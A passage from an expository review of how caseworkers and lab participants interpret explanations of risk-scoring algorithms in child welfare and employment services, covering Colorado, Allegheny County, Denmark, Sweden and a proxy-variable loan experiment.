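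If the value was True, the agency may have had so little contact with the family that nobody filled in the dates. Or the hotline may not have taken full details because the report was minor. Or the child may live with a grandmother, and the parents appear in the file only by name. A screener could think of all three explanations and still be unable to tell from the display which one applied.

This screener noticed that the obvious interpretation didn't work, but only because the sign looked wrong. If the bar had been red, she might well have decided that parents who withhold their dates of birth have something to hide, and moved on. Someone who questions only surprising entries will accept a false interpretation if it is plausible.

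The wording probably made matters worse. The researchers avoided "positive" and "negative" contributions because a higher score is a bad sign for a child. They borrowed the screeners' own terms, calling an input that raised the score a "risk factor" and one that lowered it a "protective factor". To a screener, a protective factor is a circumstance that makes abuse less likely, such as a trusted adult in the child's life. The label therefore made a fact about the model's calculation look like a claim about the family. "Lowered the score compared with the average" is clumsier, but it would not have suggested that a missing date protects a child.

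### Answers that the model could not give

The screeners also wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk. Zytek and colleagues point out that the model was not trained on causal relationships, so no explanation of it could show this. For example, ending a family's food aid wouldn't make a child safer, even if switching the food aid input to "no" in the sandbox lowered the score.

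The screeners saw this danger when they reviewed the design. They worried that people would take the sandbox as a suggestion for action or a description of how the world works, and thought it would suit supervisors reviewing past decisions better. The researchers also report that displays of this kind made participants more likely to read causes into the explanation. The screeners had asked for causal answers but recognized that the tool might only appear to give them. This shows good judgment, but they had time to discuss the design, whereas they would normally have ten minutes for a whole case.

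### Rewording the inputs

The revised screen showed ten factors by default, with a button to show the rest, because participants had complained about hundreds of entries with almost no weight. It also combined overlapping inputs. The model used the child's age both as a number and as separate yes-or-no inputs for each age band, and the two could have very different attributions, so the new screen treated them as one factor and added up their contributions. Finally, the screen made only true statements about the child, so "child has siblings: False" became "child does not have siblings".

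The team then generalized from this and four other fields, including surgery and cybersecurity. In a review of 106 papers that mention interpretable features, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, found that only 30 offered any definition or measure and that only one had measured interpretability with users. They proposed a taxonomy of their own, in which four properties matter most for people in the caseworkers' position:

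- Readable: the name uses words the reader knows. "Mother is missing date of birth" is readable and "M_miss_DOB" isn't.
- Human-worded: the name is phrased as the reader would naturally say it, like the sentence about siblings.
- Understandable: the input refers to something in the world that the reader can reason about. Age usually qualifies, and the logarithm of humidity usually doesn't.
- Meaningful: the reader has reason to believe that the input is related to the outcome.

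The missing dates of birth are understandable but not meaningful in this sense, because the screeners all knew what the entry referred to but none knew why it should matter. They had similar trouble with inputs about food aid, which seemed to them unrelated to the outcome.

The taxonomy shows the limits of rewording. A developer can make almost any input readable in an afternoon, but whether it is meaningful depends on the reader's beliefs. Zytek and colleagues note that these beliefs can be wrong, since an input may look relevant and predict nothing. To know an input's social meaning, the reader must also have a true account of it.

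Two screeners might find the label "the family receives food aid" meaningful for different reasons, even though it could hardly be plainer. One might think of hunger and debt, and the other of how families on aid meet more officials who have to report suspected abuse. Rewording the label could not show which of them was right.

Some proposed fixes remove information about what the inputs mean. The taxonomy paper suggests combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total so that screeners aren't overloaded with data. The total is easier to read, but the three kinds of referral may call for quite different responses. The paper also warns that a developer could hide the effect of race in a broad factor called "socioeconomic factors", which would look friendlier but be less honest.

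An agency could go further and retrain its model on understandable inputs alone. By October 2021, according to Zewe, the Sibyl team was working to make the model's features easier to explain. The taxonomy paper cautions that such limits may reduce a model's performance, and that a model restricted to inputs people already find meaningful can't discover unexpected patterns. Bell and colleagues cite evidence that transparent models lose little accuracy, but that evidence concerns the form of a model, not which inputs it may use, so an agency would have to measure the loss on its own data. For child welfare, it seems reasonable to give up a little accuracy to drop an input that no one can explain.

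Members of the team later built software for the rewording, described in *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In an example explanation of house prices, a median income of "1.23" becomes $34,231 and a pair of coordinates becomes the town of San Bruno. They designed the software for people who want to know what the explanation can tell them about their decision rather than how the model works. It makes the entries much easier to read, but an estate agent who learns that "San Bruno" raised the price still has to rely on her own knowledge of the town, and a more readable label may make her less likely to notice that she is doing so.

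### How caseworkers make the records

Interviews can also cover the earlier stage in which caseworkers create the values that a model later uses as inputs. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, studied job placement in Denmark, where the national labor agency had introduced an algorithm to predict long-term unemployment. They observed that caseworkers struggled to understand the algorithm's predictions and weren't sure what the predictions were useful for.

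The study began with a workshop for about 35 caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centers. They discussed a fictional client, a 40-year-old with two children, an education in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression. They then voted on whether an algorithm should make four decisions, advise on them, or not be involved. Nine voted to let the algorithm decide whether to request medical records, fourteen wanted its advice, and nobody wanted it excluded. Most also welcomed advice on whether a gentle start to an internship was right (20 of 21) and whether an internship was going well (19 of 21). They were more doubtful about advice on moving someone to a less demanding internship for health reasons, and seven of 21 wanted no algorithm involved in that decision.

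Individual interviews with four caseworkers and a manager suggested that the "simple" decision about medical records is much more complicated. One caseworker first met a client in a psychiatric hospital, where doctors may still be working out the diagnosis. Others said in later telephone interviews that they think carefully about when to ask for records, because clients may see the request as a sign of distrust. A file without medical records could therefore mean that the client is healthy, that the diagnosis isn't ready, or that the caseworker is waiting until the client trusts her.

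In the best example, a woman had used cannabis heavily for several years, and her caseworker wanted her to start treatment. Neither the addiction nor the treatment excused her under the rules from the demands on jobseekers, which include two job applications a week. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave anyway, until their next meeting, so that the woman could concentrate on starting treatment. Otherwise the woman would probably have missed appointments, and the caseworker would have had to impose a financial sanction.

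If a model later used this file, its inputs would include a period of sick leave and no sanction. A developer would take the sick leave to mean illness and the lack of a sanction to mean good cooperation. Another caseworker, who had done the same for her own clients, might guess that a colleague had made the entry as a kindness. But she couldn't tell from the entry alone whether she was right about this woman, or how often her colleagues bend the rule this way.

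Caseworkers also influence a model by what they leave out of the record. Petersen and colleagues, cited by Flügge and colleagues, found that caseworkers keep some discretion after an algorithm is introduced because they decide what information to record. One man at the workshop wanted software to warn him if a client had failed to complete any of nine internships, but he didn't want the warning archived. He may have had good reason, since every later caseworker would be able to see it in the client's file. An experienced colleague could suspect that a thin file had been kept thin on purpose, but a model can't distinguish such a file from that of a client with nothing to report.

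The interviews also show caseworkers reading too much into a record. One treated completed internships as evidence that a client could turn up for an ordinary job. This inference is plausible, but Flügge and colleagues note that an internship can go badly for many reasons, including the host company.

### Counselors on the client's side

People who help clients challenge a decision need something different from an explanation. In the University of Vienna study *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (June 2026), Schmude, Pahr and colleagues worked with social counselors on an interface for understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud. They analyzed what the counselors needed to know, derived requirements, and then designed and evaluated rough and more finished versions.

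The counselors prioritized information about the procedure and interactive tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how clients might feel. This last request did not come up in the Colorado study, where screeners held their discussions without the family. A client who reads, as some of Rotterdam's welfare recipients might have, that her children or her poor Dutch made her look like a fraudster could be too upset or ashamed to object.

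This interest in exploration contrasts with Colorado, where screeners found the sandbox helpful in only about one case in six. The difference makes sense given their tasks. A screener has a few minutes and needs to know about the child. A counselor preparing a complaint wants to know, for example, whether the system would still have flagged her client if a clerk had recorded the right address. Changing an input answers that question correctly because it is a question about the model. To show that her client has only one address, the counselor doesn't need to know why people with several addresses break the rules more often.

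The Danish caseworkers wanted support for arguments they had to make themselves, and an algorithm's advice could help them persuade a manager to pay for medical records or a client to accept an internship. One imagined telling a client that most people in the same situation had benefited from an internship. A risk score can't support that claim, since it doesn't show whom an internship helped. Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues also involved employment advisers in design, holding a workshop in which Estonian unemployment consultants developed prototype displays for the AI system they use.

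Schmude and colleagues also report that conversational explanations let counselors ask questions more flexibly. This could work well for questions about procedure or the effect of changing an input. It seems riskier for questions about why an input matters, since a fluent answer would need evidence that the agency's file often doesn't contain.

### From preferences to decisions

Interviews are good evidence of what confuses people and how they produce their records. No analysis of the Danish data table would have uncovered the story behind the sick leave. One credible case is enough to show that "sick leave" doesn't always mean illness, but finding out how often it means something else requires a larger sample of files.

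It is harder to establish what people want, because their answers change with how an interviewer asks. The Danish workshop participants were relaxed about letting an algorithm request medical records until the researchers discussed actual clients with caseworkers. Flügge and colleagues conclude that even caseworkers may oversimplify a decision when they consider it abstractly. A screener who ticks "helpful" after an invented case with nothing at stake could be oversimplifying too.

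Interviews are least useful for checking whether a caseworker has interpreted an attribution correctly. The researcher needs to know the correct interpretation, and the Sibyl team had no independent account of why missing dates of birth lowered a score. They also couldn't judge the screening decisions, because the generated data had no real outcomes. The screeners' preference for the case details is therefore not evidence that those details improved their decisions. Measuring that requires an experiment like the one in the European employment agency. In October 2021, Zewe reported that the Sibyl team planned a quantitative study of the tool's effect on decisions in real cases, and would prepare to deploy it once the evaluations were complete.

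## Caseworkers at work with deployed systems

Hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score on real cases since August 2016. The score comes without an explanation, so their beliefs about its inputs come mostly from experience and guesswork. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the county's model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, as the longest-lasting and most prominent tool of its kind.

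### What the Allegheny tool predicts and shows

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report alleging child abuse. The tool helps staff decide whether to investigate other reports, such as those about neglect or a caregiver's drug use. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that the model estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. The developers built it from nearly 77,000 past reports and had 800 possible inputs to choose from.

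The first version contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years if the county did investigate. The tool displayed only the higher score, so a screener who saw a 17 couldn't tell which event it predicted. The county later dropped the first model because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

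A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The tool normally shows a number from 1 to 20. Under the rules in the county's 2024 paper, it replaces the number with a "high-risk protocol" message if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household. A "low-risk protocol" message appears if the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven. The messages set a default decision, which supervisors can override. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

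According to Cheng and colleagues, the first version used demographic data, child welfare history, criminal history, public behavioral health records and use of public assistance. In November 2018, the county removed the public assistance data and added birth records. That year it also added the broad type of allegation, because screeners wanted the score to reflect what the caller had reported.

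The behavioral health records are the inputs closest to disability. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that a record of substance abuse slightly raises the score, but a record of a neurotic disorder slightly lowers it. People with such a disorder on record may already be getting help, or their problems may be milder than those of other people in the database. If the records cover only publicly funded treatment, as their name suggests, a parent with private insurance could have the same disorder and no record of it. As with the missing dates of birth in Colorado, a screener could think of all these explanations and have no way to choose between them.

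### What the screeners guessed

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. They watched the supervisors make 14 decisions and the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool.

The county publishes detailed documentation of the model. In *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues), the model's developers list "transparency by design" among the reasons for its success. But the county told its staff little about how the model worked, because it feared that they would adjust a family's data to get the score they wanted. One screener who had used the tool for years asked a researcher what its inputs were.

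So the staff investigated the model themselves. Screeners made informal bets on what a family's score would be. They also ran the tool with and without a particular relative and compared the two scores. This kind of "what if" query is a reasonable way to learn about a model, but they couldn't alter much in a real family's file, and the results were sometimes baffling. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

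Kawakami and colleagues compared four common beliefs with the published weights:

| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past reports raise the score | Correct |
| More contact with public services raises it | Partly correct: substance abuse and juvenile probation raise it, a neurotic disorder lowers it, and public assistance no longer counts |
| More people in the report raise it | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lower it |
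| Younger victims raise it | Largely correct |

This is a good result for people who had almost no official information. But the study checked only the direction of each input's effect, so it can't show whether staff knew which inputs mattered most.

They also made mistakes about the model's inputs. A supervisor named public assistance as one of the things driving the score nearly three years after the county had removed it from the model. Long experience did not prevent such mistakes, because what someone had learned about the first version could be wrong for the second. A list of attributions would have helped here, since public assistance would not have appeared on it.

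The mistake about family size is subtler, because staff had seen scores rise when they added people to a report. If the added person is a child who is also an alleged victim, the model applies a positive weight for the victim and a negative weight for the child, and the total can still rise. Staff could correctly describe what happens when they add a person but still misunderstand how the number of children affects the score. Separate attributions would have shown the two opposing effects, though not why more children should mean a lower risk of removal.

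One screener did offer an explanation of why something carried weight, saying that the risk of removal within two years was "inherently going to be increased by our involvement", because only the agency can remove children. This is a good insight into the outcome the model predicts. A family with many past reports may score highly partly because the agency already knows it and is more likely to step in again. But neither the screener nor the researchers could tell how much of the weight on past reports came from this and how much from danger to the child. The researchers could check guesses about the model against its published weights, but they had no comparable record of why each input predicted removal.

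### Knowing that a score is wrong

Screeners had better grounds for judging a score when they knew facts about the particular family. In one case, a score seemed to be high mainly because the tool had included the records of a child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nothing else in the report suggested immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behavior by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff sent the case for investigation.

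These decisions required very little understanding of the model. In the first, the screener had to guess that the father's records had raised the score and know that he was absent. She didn't need to know why fathers' records predict removal in other families. In the second, she only had to recognize that the caller had told her something that wasn't in the tool's data. Someone can therefore be good at spotting a wrong score from the facts of a case but poor at explaining why an input carries weight.

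Many of the overrides fall somewhere between the two. Screeners suspected that some families had high scores only because separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute, and they used their phone conversations to decide whether this was happening. They knew how reports come about, which was the knowledge they needed to interpret one of the model's inputs, the number of past reports. They learned what that number meant for a particular family, but not how many other families with long histories were also in custody disputes.

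An old criminal record is a harder case. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study by Cheng and colleagues, quotes a worker who thought that someone's prison sentence ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may well be right about a parent who has since turned their life around, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because an old conviction can keep a parent out of work or decent housing for years. The worker had a reason to set the record aside but had not explained why it predicted removal.

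None of these stories includes what happened to the child afterwards. A technical fault provides better evidence that staff could resist wrong scores. For more than a year after the launch, it caused the tool to show incorrect scores for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the decisions in these cases with both the scores on the screen and the scores the tool should have shown. According to the county's summary of their results, the decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, even though staff had never seen the correct scores.

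The screeners may have recognized some of the faulty scores, but the same result could have occurred if they hadn't. A screener who ignored the score and judged each family on its history and the caller's allegations would still have made decisions that matched the correct score better than a faulty one, because the correct score also summarizes much of that history. The screeners can't have ignored the tool entirely, since their decisions moved closer to the predicted risk of removal after its launch. They probably gave the score some weight and their own reading of the records more. Kawakami and colleagues saw staff compare scores with details that the tool lacked, which supports this interpretation.

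In either case, staff could protect families from some faulty scores without seeing feature attributions. The finding doesn't show that they could detect a misleading input when the score was calculated correctly. A software fault makes the score disagree with the records the screener has, whereas a score based on misleading records will agree with them.

### Pressure to agree

An override also reveals less about a caseworker's judgment when the agency discourages overrides. Staff in Allegheny knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the high-risk protocol, and some said they had gone along with a score against their own judgment. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation, but they then saw her change one from "don't investigate" to "investigate" because of a high score that was still too low to trigger the protocol.

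Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors still screened out 21 percent of the children whom the first version had marked for mandatory investigation. Supervisors had to write down their reasons each time. These notes could have helped identify inputs that produced misleading scores, since the people writing them knew the families. But staff felt that the county mostly replied by explaining why the score was right, and some gave up sending feedback.

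In its 2024 paper, the county acknowledges that screeners had little understanding of how the tool calculated its scores, although they had received training. It adds that human judgment also has serious flaws, since before the tool was introduced, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county seems to measure risk here by the model's own score, in which case some of these decisions may have been disagreements with the model rather than mistakes. The county interprets the research as evidence that staff use the tool carefully. In April 2024, it was still using the tool and planned more work on how screeners interact with it.

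In discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, participants objected to the use of demographic factors and ZIP codes, among other things. The county replied that many of these concerns did not appear justified and that nobody had shown participants the evidence that such tools had reduced racial gaps. The county's point about outcomes is fair, but a parent wouldn't learn from it why a particular input belongs in the model.

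### Racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues studied whether staff narrowed or widened the tool's racial disparities. They compared actual decisions from 2016 to 2018 with what would have happened if the agency had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They reported that staff had reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9.

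The county then sent them corrected data, and in April 2022 Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published an *Extended Analysis* with new figures. The corrected results are:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

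Staff who used the tool produced a smaller gap than this imaginary agency would have. How much smaller depends partly on the cutoff. In the original data, a cutoff of 15 gave the imaginary agency its second-largest gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20, though the gap in staff decisions was smaller than the agency's at every cutoff in that range.

The first row makes the finding weaker evidence of skill with an algorithm, because the gap was already 7.8 points before the tool existed. Staff may have studied each score and corrected for its bias, but the figures would be the same if they had largely carried on as before.

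The corrected data also reversed the accuracy comparison. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the new one, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as right if the authorities removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate. The measure is also awkward because investigating a family can affect whether the child is removed, and screeners care more about whether the child is safe now.

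Other research attributes more of the reduction in racial gaps to the tool. Rittenhouse (2026) compared changes in racial gaps between reports that went through the tool and reports it did not affect, and found that the tool reduced the gaps in both investigations and removals from home. The county cites earlier results from this evaluation, in which the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere, also found that access to a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children.

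These findings are compatible with those of Stapleton and colleagues, since a tool can narrow the gap in staff decisions even if its scores alone would produce a wider one. But none of these studies shows that screeners recognized which inputs carried information about race. Some of the staff in Kawakami and colleagues' study believed that the tool gave higher scores to poor families and families of color, but they weren't sure whether it used race and income directly or reflected them through other inputs. A screener who discounts an old conviction or a string of malicious reports could reduce the gap without settling that question.

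### Do other agencies show the same pattern?

Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, held 26 interviews at two county agencies and observed staff using a tool on seven occasions. They then discussed their first findings with 39 people in eleven focus groups. Supervisors there looked up the tool's prediction during a team meeting. The team compared it with the report and the family's history, then made a decision that might or might not match the prediction.

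Staff, particularly supervisors, found the tool a compelling source of extra information. But they also said that they had a limited understanding of it, that the explanations were poor, and that its predictions didn't fit the content of the report or the legal requirements. This broadly matches the pattern in Allegheny, despite the different working arrangement. The researchers' conference abstract doesn't name the agencies or list what staff believed about individual inputs, so it doesn't show whether their guesses were as good as those of staff in Allegheny.

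*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. Staff in Allegheny also had trouble with mid-range scores and said they wanted to know what lay behind them. That request seems sensible, because a score of 12 could come from a family with nothing remarkable in its records or from one with several serious problems and several strengths, and these families might need very different responses.

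### Sweden's ranked factors

Sweden's Public Employment Service does give its caseworkers reasons. In 2020, it introduced a model to help decide who should join Prepare and Match, a program in which private providers coach jobseekers. The model is a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and is very hard to interpret. The agency trained it on 1.1 million jobseeker records spanning ten years. Its 26 inputs include age, sex, education and past unemployment, as well as figures on unemployment, income, education and citizenship in the person's postal area.

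*Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Berman's linguistic analysis of the system, describes how it reaches a decision. The network first estimates the jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. A separate rule then combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed and assigns them to one of three groups: too near the job market for the program, suitable for it, or too far away. The agency adjusts the cutoffs from time to time, partly to keep the number of participants within its budget, so a jobseeker could become "too near the job market" without their own situation changing.

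The caseworker sees a recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. The jobseeker's letter names four, for example "your unemployment duration, your unemployment history, your city of residence, and working time". It doesn't give the jobseeker's value for any of them or show which way each one influenced the decision.

The agency ranks unemployment duration first for every jobseeker. It uses LIME, an alternative to SHAP, to rank the other factors by how much they affected the jobseeker's estimated chance of finding work. The letter, however, presents them as reasons for the final decision.

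Berman uses the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks to show how this can mislead. The network gives this person a 40 percent chance of finding work, and their age lowered that estimate considerably. The rule still classes them as too near the job market because they lost their job so recently. The letter lists age among the main factors, so the jobseeker will probably conclude that the agency considers 50 a good age for finding work, when their age counted against them.

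Even an experienced caseworker would struggle to catch this. She could also think of reasons a 50-year-old would be close to the job market, such as a long work history and good contacts, and she can't check them against the ranked list because it doesn't show whether age raises or lowers the prediction.

Berman compares lists of factors with ordinary explanations that leave a premise unstated. A doctor who recommends a flu vaccine to an 80-year-old "due to your age" doesn't have to add that flu is more dangerous for old people, because the patient already knows. A list of factors also leaves the reader to fill in the missing premise. This usually works with a doctor because doctor and patient rely on the same knowledge. But a neural network may have used the factor quite differently, and a reader who supplies the wrong premise will still feel that they have understood.

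Some entries are so vague that caseworkers may guess at what they cover. A caseworker who reads "city of residence" will probably think of local employers or the journey to work. The model also uses the share of foreign citizens in the jobseeker's postal area, but the label doesn't show whether the entry includes this.

Caseworkers interviewed in an earlier evaluation said they sometimes couldn't work out what had determined a decision. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, found that the agency's managers also lacked a thorough technical understanding of the system. They recommend simplifying its logic and giving caseworkers more discretion.

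Berman suggests that as long as the agency keeps the neural network, its letters should leave out the factors and explain the cutoffs instead. The agency could tell a jobseeker that their need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the program accepts people between 3 and 7. Jobseekers would have less to misread and could see how close they were to a different decision. An interpretable model would allow the agency to give real reasons. Denmark's employment service has used a decision tree with only five inputs, which assigns an 83 percent risk of staying unemployed to anyone who doubts that they will find a job. A caseworker can follow that rule in seconds, though she would still have to find out why the jobseeker is pessimistic.

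### When Swedish caseworkers disagreed with the model

Sweden also provides the best evidence here on whether caseworkers improve decisions when they depart from a model. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The caseworkers decided whether jobseekers should look for work on their own or join a program, either coaching or something more intensive such as training.

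Rambjer relied on the agency's nearly random assignment of caseworkers. Simply comparing the people caseworkers sent to programs with those they didn't would prove little, because the two groups differed from the start. A jobseeker chooses a time for a remote meeting and gets whichever caseworker has that slot, so each caseworker sees a similar mix of people. The caseworkers in the study also didn't coach jobseekers or monitor their search, so differences in results should come mainly from their decisions.

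Rambjer first asked whether caseworkers reserved programs for the people who needed them most. Nobody can know whether someone who joined a program would have found work without it. But suppose two caseworkers each see 200 similar jobseekers and each leave 100 to search alone. If 60 of the first caseworker's hundred find work and only 55 of the second's do, the first was better at identifying people who could find work without help. Caseworkers differ in how many people they send to programs, and Rambjer used this variation to estimate the employment rate among people the algorithm would have left to search alone.

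Overall, caseworkers did worse than the algorithm, and only one in five did better. Among the people caseworkers left to search alone, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the caseworkers had followed every recommendation.

The second question was whether departing from the algorithm's recommendations helped more people into work overall. A high risk doesn't show that help will be effective, so a caseworker could choose people with better prospects and still raise employment more. Rambjer compared caseworkers who often departed from the recommendations with those who rarely did, and found that departures lowered employment. On average, departures made the decisions worse on both counts.

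Following the algorithm produced better results than the caseworkers' changes, even though the algorithm was mediocre. It classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. It had also learned from incomplete records. When the agency checked a sample of its files by hand, between 20 and 25 percent contained notes about a job or course that had never been entered in the database.

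Caseworkers had some skill at judging who would soon find work. They had to record a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation for coaching. When the reason was that the jobseeker would soon find work alone, employment was higher than random selection would have produced. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction can't explain the whole result and that caseworkers were probably also pursuing other aims. For example, they had instructions to consider a jobseeker's own wishes.

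The algorithm recommended programs to immigrants more often than their chances of finding work warranted. Caseworkers offset this by sending more natives to programs. Employment among natives then fell, and employment among immigrants didn't change. A caseworker who thought the model relied too heavily on country of birth would have been right about the pattern, but this correction would not have helped either group.

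The study is limited as evidence about the value of domain knowledge. It covers remote meetings at central offices but leaves out local offices, which handle people who need a translator or can't register online. Their records are probably the hardest to interpret, and a local caseworker who meets them in person might do better. Caseworkers also needed a committee's approval to move someone into coaching against the recommendation. The paper is a draft and follows jobseekers for at most a year.

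The results from Sweden and Allegheny are compatible. In Allegheny, software had given some families the wrong score, and staff had each family's records and often a detailed account from a caller. In Sweden, the algorithm was working as designed, and caseworkers had a remote meeting in which to find something it had missed.

It is harder to know what the explanations contributed. Allegheny's staff saw no attributions, so their good guesses and sensible overrides show what experienced people can do without them. Sweden's caseworkers had the ranked factors, but Rambjer compared their decisions with the algorithm's recommendations, not with decisions by colleagues who had no list. The study therefore could not show whether the factors led caseworkers into some of their worse departures from the recommendations or prevented others.

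## Laboratory experiments on protected and proxy variables

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can show an explanation to randomly chosen participants and withhold it from the rest, which provides the comparison that was missing in Sweden. They can also build a proxy into the model themselves, so they know what the input stands for. The Sibyl team in Colorado, by contrast, never knew why missing dates of birth mattered.

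### A women's college as a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of whether people recover what a proxy stands for. The researchers recruited 350 people in the United States online and asked them to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time or late. The loan records were real, but the researchers added an invented gender to each one. Two women repaid on time for every three who were late, and the ratio was reversed for men. Some participants worked with a model that used this gender, a protected characteristic under discrimination law.

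For the other participants, the researchers replaced gender with an invented college. Most of the colleges admitted both sexes, but some were women's colleges. This second model did not have gender as an input, but it could still mark women down for attending a women's college.

Participants saw five facts about each applicant, such as the loan size and the person's occupation, along with the applicant's gender or college and the model's prediction. Those in the explanation groups also saw a bar for each of these inputs, blue if it pointed towards repayment on time and red if it pointed towards late payment. The model used nine other inputs that participants did not see, so the chart was incomplete, like the counselor's list of six.

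In every round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Women's approval rate was therefore two-thirds of men's. A participant who corrected for the model's bias would end up with a ratio closer to 1.

When the explanation listed gender, seeing it made people much more likely to notice the bias, and their average rating of the model's fairness across genders fell by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. When the explanation listed the college, the rating did not change significantly. Most people apparently didn't connect the red bar next to a women's college with the applicant's sex.

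Participants' decisions became less fair in both cases. The explanation reduced the share of women whom participants expected to repay on time by 13 percentage points when it listed gender and by 7 points when it listed the college. The share for men hardly changed. Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's, but the explanation had moved them closer to the model's.

Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Without an explanation, people judged colleges by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With an explanation, some followed the model and wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college". This was false, because the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings. The college predicted late payment only because the researchers had linked it to gender and gender to late payment. These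 participants took a red bar to mean that the college was bad, and nothing on the screen could have shown them that this was wrong.

Accuracy rose slightly when people saw explanations, by 4 percentage points in the gender condition and 2 in the college condition. This is weak evidence that explanations helped. The researchers had built the link between women and late payment into both the data and their estimate of the right answers, so anyone who rejected more women would tend to score better.

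The test was also rather hard for the participants. Each saw only ten applicants before rating the model's fairness, and some of the five women among those applicants may have gone to mixed colleges. Nobody had asked the participants to look for bias. A caseworker who sees the same inputs every day has many more chances to notice a pattern.

### Telling people what the proxy stands for

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model had approved women at about 65 percent of the rate for men, and that this fell short of the 80 percent rule American regulators use as evidence of discrimination. Some participants who saw colleges also received a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others received only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip codes and race as the example. Everyone then judged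 ten more applicants.

The table shows the change in the fairness rating and in the ratio of women's to men's approval rates. A lower rating means people noticed more unfairness, and a higher ratio means their decisions were more equal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| What changed | Gender: rating | Gender: ratio | College: rating | College: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
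| Bias disclosed, no explanation | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Bias and college chart disclosed, no explanation | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Bias and college chart disclosed, with explanation | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanation and all disclosures, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Telling people what the colleges stood for clearly helped them see the problem. It also made decisions more equal among people who received an explanation. They could see which applicants the model had marked down for their college and change their judgment of those applicants. People who received the chart without an explanation could see which applicants had gone to women's colleges, but not how much the college had affected each prediction.

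The last row is less encouraging, because people who had both the explanation and the disclosures decided about as equally as people who had neither. The disclosures mostly offset the harm from the explanation. Using both would do little for an agency that wants fairer decisions, but an agency that has already decided to display attributions has good reason to add the disclosures.

Every group received some disclosure in the second round, so practice may account for part of the change. It probably accounts for little, because the people who were told only about the bias and had no explanation did not change significantly.

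Some participants also forgot which colleges were for women. An agency could avoid this by labeling the entry, as in "college: Bryn Mawr (a women's college)". Others remembered but didn't care, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Even a perfect disclosure would supply only part of an input's social meaning. People could see from the chart that a women's college indicates a woman, but not why women had paid late. The researchers had made up the connection, so there was no explanation to give. In an employment office, a connection like this would have a real reason, which a table of correlations wouldn't show.

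### Highlighting words about gender

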